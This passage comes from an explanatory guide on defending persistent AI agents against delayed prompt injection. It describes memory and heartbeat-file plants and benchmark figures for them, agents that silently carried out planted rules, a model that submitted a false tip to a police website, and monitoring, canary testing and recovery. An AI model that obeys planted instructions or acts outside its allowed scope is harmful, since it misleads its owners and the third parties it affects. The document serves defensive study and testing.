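*AgentKernel* (2026) compares tagging whole sessions with tagging individual items. Giving everything in a session the worst tag of any item in it is safe, but nearly everything ends up with the same tag, which makes the tags useless for interactive agents. Tagging each memory separately restricts less of the agent's work, but an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between sources, and an item may then get a safer tag than it should. *AgentKernel* uses per-item tags despite this risk and adds a separate limit in the operating system to contain mistakes.

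*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, a still narrower tool that tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a tool call. Narisetty and colleagues doubt that software can do this reliably from outside the model. Such software can record the model's inputs and outputs, but not how the model turned a stranger's sentence into an address. Without that information, tagging the whole context blocks too much because it assumes that anything the model read may have influenced anything it did.

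*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent start a temporary copy of itself, which reads the stranger's text and gets the tag. The copy can return only an answer from a fixed set, such as "bug", "question" or "duplicate", and the software then deletes the copy. The main agent's tags don't change. In 1,320 test runs with the protection on, no attack succeeded, and the agent kept between 64% and 91% of its usefulness. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2% for attacks like those in the benchmarks.

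A hostile issue can still make the temporary copy choose the wrong answer from the set. It could get a genuine bug report marked as a duplicate, which some attackers on GitHub have tried. Kravchenko and colleagues let the owner decide whether a restricted answer also counts as trusted.

Splitting the work permanently among several agents helps in a similar way, up to a point. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation, run without a language model, of how a restrictive tag spreads through groups of agents that keep any tag they receive. Each task had 20 linked tool calls, some of which introduced the tag, and the researchers measured the share of calls that ended up tagged.

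Tags spread less when there were more agents and when only a few agents had the tagging tools. But the number of connections to watch can grow with the square of the number of agents, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for twenty. Of the standard layouts, routing everything through a central coordinator spread tags the most, because the coordinator picks up every tag and passes it on. With five working agents and four tagging calls, the share of tagged calls was about five percentage points higher than with direct links between the agents that needed them. No layout stopped the spread completely.

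Some actions, such as replying to a stranger's issue, depend on outside text however well the owner divides the work. Under Maloyan and Namiot's rule, every such reply needs approval, so a triage agent would be useless overnight. Microsoft's rule for the comment tool is more practical. It applies the Rule of Two to each call, so a stranger's text can lead to a public comment as long as the run has read nothing private. Narisetty and colleagues give a harder example, an agent that adds meetings to its owner's calendar when an email proposes one, and they know of no general account of which such tasks can be made safe.

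For the developer's agent, the measures could combine like this:

| Job | Session | How outside text reaches the model | What may run without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | New for each issue | Directly, without outsiders' hidden text | Labels and public comments, if the run has read nothing private |
| Pull requests | New for each update; tests run in a sandbox with no keys or network | Directly, as code and test output | Review comments, which a separate program posts |
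| Build log | New for each failure | A tool-less model picks a repair from the developer's list | Repairs on the list |
| Inbox | New for each check | A tool-less model answers "urgent", "security report" or "neither" | Alerts to the developer, and the fixed acknowledgement |
| The developer's own requests | Separate, with no watched sources | Only when the developer asks for it | Anything that rests on the developer's words alone |

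The four automatic jobs keep separate notes, so a stranger's emailed recommendation of a library mirror reaches the build job only if the developer copies it there.

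## Test the agent over days, detect a compromise and recover

Separate notes for each job should keep the stranger's mirror out of the build job. The developer can't confirm this from the settings, because two jobs may still share a download cache or a rule file that nobody listed. The developer needs a test that runs long enough for planted text to travel from one job to another.

### Why single-session tests miss delayed effects

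Many of the defence results so far come from AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security cases. *Bad Memory* (2026) explains that AgentDojo delivers each attack as data that a tool returns during a single task. The benchmark then measures whether the attack succeeded and how much of the ordinary work the agent still did. An agent that correctly summarises an inbox but also saves a stranger's mirror as a note would pass, because nothing bad has happened by the time the task ends.

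Several benchmarks from 2026 test agents beyond the first session. In each of the 486 cases built by Xie and colleagues, the agent receives a hostile request, the session ends and the conversation is discarded. The agent then receives a harmless request in a new session, with only the stored files and memory carried over. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) puts two ordinary sessions between the injection and the request that might trigger it. Its tests also discard the first conversation, because an agent that could reread the hostile text there would face an ordinary injection in a long context.

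Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested both memory and heartbeat. Their benchmark has 101 attacks, of which 35 act at once, 30 go through the heartbeat file and 36 go through long-term memory. They scored two events separately: whether the agent saved the hostile instruction (the plant) and whether it later acted on it (the trigger). The chance of a complete attack is the product of the two:

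P(attack) = P(plant) × P(trigger, given a plant)

The models differed widely in how often they saved the instruction. In the 30 heartbeat attacks, GPT-5.4 saved it once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times and Qwen3-235B 28 times. But each of the five models tested carried out more than 80% of the instructions it saved in the heartbeat file. That rate varied more for instructions saved in memory. GLM-5 carried out fewer than half of those it saved there, because it often asked for confirmation before contacting an unfamiliar outside address.

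The researchers then started five later sessions and found little or no decline. Qwen acted on the heartbeat instruction in 76.7% of cases in the first of these and 70.0% in the fifth. This is not very surprising, because each session loaded the same file into an empty conversation and so gave the model nearly the same input. A real agent does other work between sessions, which may bury the instruction among newer notes or copy it somewhere else.

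### Plant a marker and keep working

Maloyan and Namiot's preregistered study fills the gap with 50 ordinary turns. It measures outcomes with canaries, harmless stand-ins that show when an attack would have worked: invented secrets and contacts, mailboxes that only collect what arrives, marker files in a sandbox, and scheduled jobs on an isolated machine. Ordinary code can check whether a canary mailbox received anything. Xu and colleagues also scored their runs with fixed rules, partly because a language model judge would read the attack text and could be manipulated by it too.

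The developer can adapt this design to follow the mirror recommendation.

1. Copy the agent into a test account with fake keys, and register a web address that does nothing except record visits.
2. From an outside account, send the agent one email that recommends this address as a mirror for a library. The address is the marker.
3. Let the inbox job run on its usual timer.
4. Give the agent 50 turns of ordinary work across all its jobs, using old issues, builds and mail.
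5. End every session, but keep the notes, files, caches and scheduled jobs.
6. Break a build by removing that library, and let the log wake the agent.
7. Check whether anything visited the address, then search everything the agent can write for it.

The search matters even when nobody visited the address, because a marker left unused in the notes may take effect in a later build. The search can also reveal that the agent tried to use a marker and a gate stopped it, which means the text misled the model.

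Two comparison groups make the result easier to interpret. The first is the developer's original agent, which shared its notes between jobs. If the marker never affects that agent either, the test is probably too weak to evaluate the new design. In the second, the developer asks the agent to read the same email, a comparison the heartbeat experiments lacked.

Maloyan and Namiot also plan 50 harmless tasks to measure how much each defence impairs ordinary work. Experiments by Xu and colleagues show why this is necessary. When they added a general warning to the agent's instructions to treat stored text with caution, heartbeat and memory attacks no longer succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the agent's score on ordinary work during attacks fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. For the developer's agent, the harmless tasks should include repairing a build with a permitted fix and alerting the developer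 to an urgent message from a stranger.

If more than one person talks to the agent, the test should also cover changes of user. Nityesh Agarwal, an engineer at the publishing and consulting company Every, describes an always-on agent that colleagues message in Slack. A review of its defences found that a colleague who continued a thread started by an administrator could inherit the administrator's permissions until the process ended. A test that opens a new conversation for each person would miss this flaw.

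### How many runs are enough

If an attack works in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Seeing no successes in 300 runs is therefore still consistent with a success rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no attack succeeds in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 3/n.

| Runs without a success | Highest rate still plausible |
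|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

Maloyan and Namiot plan at least 200 runs per condition, which would easily show whether a gate stops an attack that otherwise works 95% of the time, but would usually miss the difference between a 5% rate and a 2% rate. Because they plan eight comparisons, any of which could show an effect by chance, they will require stronger evidence for each one than they would for a single comparison. Xu and colleagues had far fewer runs. One of 30 heartbeat attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, with an interval from 0% to 11%, so the difference from Sonnet 4.6, where three of 30 succeeded, may be due to chance.

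Delayed attacks also take more runs to test than immediate ones. If the agent saves the marker in 3% of runs, only about six runs in 200 reach the later stage, too few to learn much about how the agent treats a saved marker. The developer can measure that stage separately by writing the note into memory by hand and starting the test from there.

With three groups, 200 runs per group and 50 turns per run, the full design takes 30,000 turns, which is too many for most individual developers. Twenty runs per group would still expose a serious vulnerability. Gates don't need repeated runs because they are ordinary code. The developer can send a forbidden call straight to the gate, without involving a model, and if the call gets through, the gate has a bug. Maloyan and Namiot used 42 similar tests to check their own gate and its connections to OpenClaw's code.

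The arithmetic covers only the texts in the test, so running one email 300 times shows only how the agent treats that email. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an automated researcher studied how Claude Code and Codex failed on one set of tasks, then got one attempt at each of a set of new tasks. The agents ran on three Chinese models. On a benchmark of injections in shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, published attacks succeeded against Claude Code in 10.7% of cases and the researcher's adapted ones in 25.0%. For Codex the figures were 5.4% and 20.2%. On another benchmark the adapted attacks did no better than the published ones, so a fixed test doesn't always understate the risk. But the developer can't know in advance which case applies, and should rewrite the test email each time the attack fails, as a patient attacker would.

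### Record what the agent did while nobody watched

Tests run before the agent starts work and after each change to it. Between tests, the owner depends on records. The green status on a Claude Code routine is not enough, because Anthropic notes that blocked network requests, missing tools and failed tasks appear only in the transcript.

A normal-looking transcript is also weak evidence that an agent hasn't been compromised. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted rules in agents' memories, then gave the agents ordinary tasks in a new session. In one example, an imported note contained a rule about which company to name as the recipient in future expense summaries. After the researchers removed the note, the agent still produced a complete summary that sent the reimbursement to the wrong company. Across four combinations of agent and model, 55.7% of the runs in which the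 agent had saved the rule ended with the attacker's choice in the finished work and no sign of trouble along the way. The agents had been asked to adopt a workflow convention when they met the rule, so the study is weaker evidence of how often agents save such rules in ordinary use. An owner who read only the transcripts of failed runs would have missed all of these cases.

The log therefore needs to connect runs to one another. For each run, the software around the model should record what triggered the run, which sources the agent read and who wrote them, what it saved, and what it did, including the destination. With the developer's original agent, the mirror attack would leave two entries.

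| When | Trigger | Read | Saved | Did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 2:30 a.m. | Inbox timer | Email from an unknown sender | Note 118: a mirror for the library | Nothing |
| Day 15, 4:10 a.m. | Build error | Build log; note 118 | New address in the release file | Pushed the change |

Each entry looks harmless alone, but the note's number links the changed release file to the email. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The log should come from the software's record of each call, since a hijacked model can describe its work however the attacker likes.

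Agarwal's team logs every session, tool call, command and installed package, and uses the logs to reconstruct what happened when something looks wrong. The team ranks logging as its least reliable layer of defence because it works only after the fact. The team also reads the model's written reasoning to see whether hostile text influenced it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

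Few people read a full log every day, so a small program outside the agent should watch for a handful of changes that rarely have a legitimate cause.

| Alert | How the program notices | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| A new or changed scheduled job or watch | Compares the current list with the last approved one | The health check that reports to a stranger |
| A changed instruction, rule, skill or shell startup file | Compares checksums | New orders in a heartbeat checklist |
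| A new destination for mail, web requests or downloads | Compares each address with those already in use | The mirror in the release file |
| An event without a run, or a run without an answer | Counts both | An agent that an attacker has silenced |

The last alert also covers a limit in the products. During the routines preview, Anthropic caps the number of GitHub events a routine handles per hour and drops the rest. An outsider who opened enough pull requests might reach the cap and keep the agent from looking at another one.

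Alerts should go to the developer's phone, not the inbox, since the agent reads the inbox and may be able to change it. They also have to be rare, because an owner who gets 30 a day will dismiss them as quickly as people dismiss approval prompts.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

An October 2026 disclosure by Anthropic shows how long an unattended action can go unnoticed even when nobody is trying to hide it. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip to a police site that collects information on unsolved murders (*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

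Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the tip described seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

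According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police had not known about the tip because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step for later tests.

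The transcript existed all along, so better logging alone would not have shortened the delay. An alert on the first form sent to a new site might have shortened it, but an agent that visits random sites would set it off constantly. A rule against submitting forms would suit that job better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* has since described a faster kind of detection for its tests. A classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might still have let the tip through, because the model was filling in a form on a site it had been sent to.

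The 72 days are also a minimum for how long the developer keeps logs. If the log had been deleted after a month, nobody could have traced the tip to the run that sent it.

### Recover in the right order

When a chat assistant without a memory starts behaving oddly, its user can close the conversation and start a clean one. This prevents the hostile text from doing anything more, though it can't undo earlier harm such as sent mail or a leaked password. Closing an always-on agent's session changes much less, because the next event starts another session with the same notes, files and scheduled jobs.

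If the developer of the original agent wakes to an alert that the release file now downloads a library from an unfamiliar address, the order of the next steps matters.

1. **Stop the triggers.** The developer turns off the inbox timer, the GitHub events and the build watch, ends any running session, and checks the computer's own scheduler. Otherwise the agent may read the same email again during the cleanup. Pausing is better than deleting, because it keeps the configuration for inspection. Products may have several switches. In a Claude Code routine, the pause control sits with the schedule, while GitHub triggers and the tokens that let other software start a run have their own settings. The developer then copies the logs, notes and files before changing any of them.

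2. **Revoke the credentials.** Working from another device, the developer cancels the agent's GitHub key, its access to the mailbox and any publishing keys, then confirms that each old key fails. That last check would have caught Cline's mistake with its npm key. If an attacker has copied a key, they can use it from their own machine until it expires or the owner revokes it, whether or not the agent is running. If a theft is plainly under way, this step can't wait for the first. New keys should wait until the next step is complete, or whatever is still planted may pass them on too.

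3. **Inspect and restore the persistent state.** The developer works through everything the agent can write: notes, instructions, rule files, build files, caches, startup files and scheduled tasks. Scheduled tasks come first because one of them may rewrite a file as soon as the developer repairs it, as the task in Zenity's demonstration did every two minutes. The agent itself shouldn't do the cleaning. When Xu and colleagues told agents that they could inspect their stored files, edit them and challenge suspicious entries, the agents did not remove or correct a single one.

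4. **Review the actions back to the first bad read.** The log leads from the release file to note 118, and from there to the email on day 1. The developer then reads forward from day 1, through every run that used the note or anything made from it, including runs that looked successful. They check comments, mail, code changes and releases. If this turns up an earlier hostile message, the backup from step 3 may already contain planted text, and the developer has to restore an older one.

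Some effects reach beyond the developer's systems. If GitHub's servers built a release from the changed file, restoring the file doesn't help people who have already installed that release. The developer has to withdraw the release, publish a clean version and tell those users what the bad one contained.

The email is still in the inbox, so the developer keeps a copy as evidence and moves the original to a place where the agent can't read it. They then issue new, narrower keys and run the marker test again, this time with a harmless copy of the real email. If the marker stays out of the release file, they can switch the jobs back on one at a time, starting with those that can only label issues or send the developer an alert.
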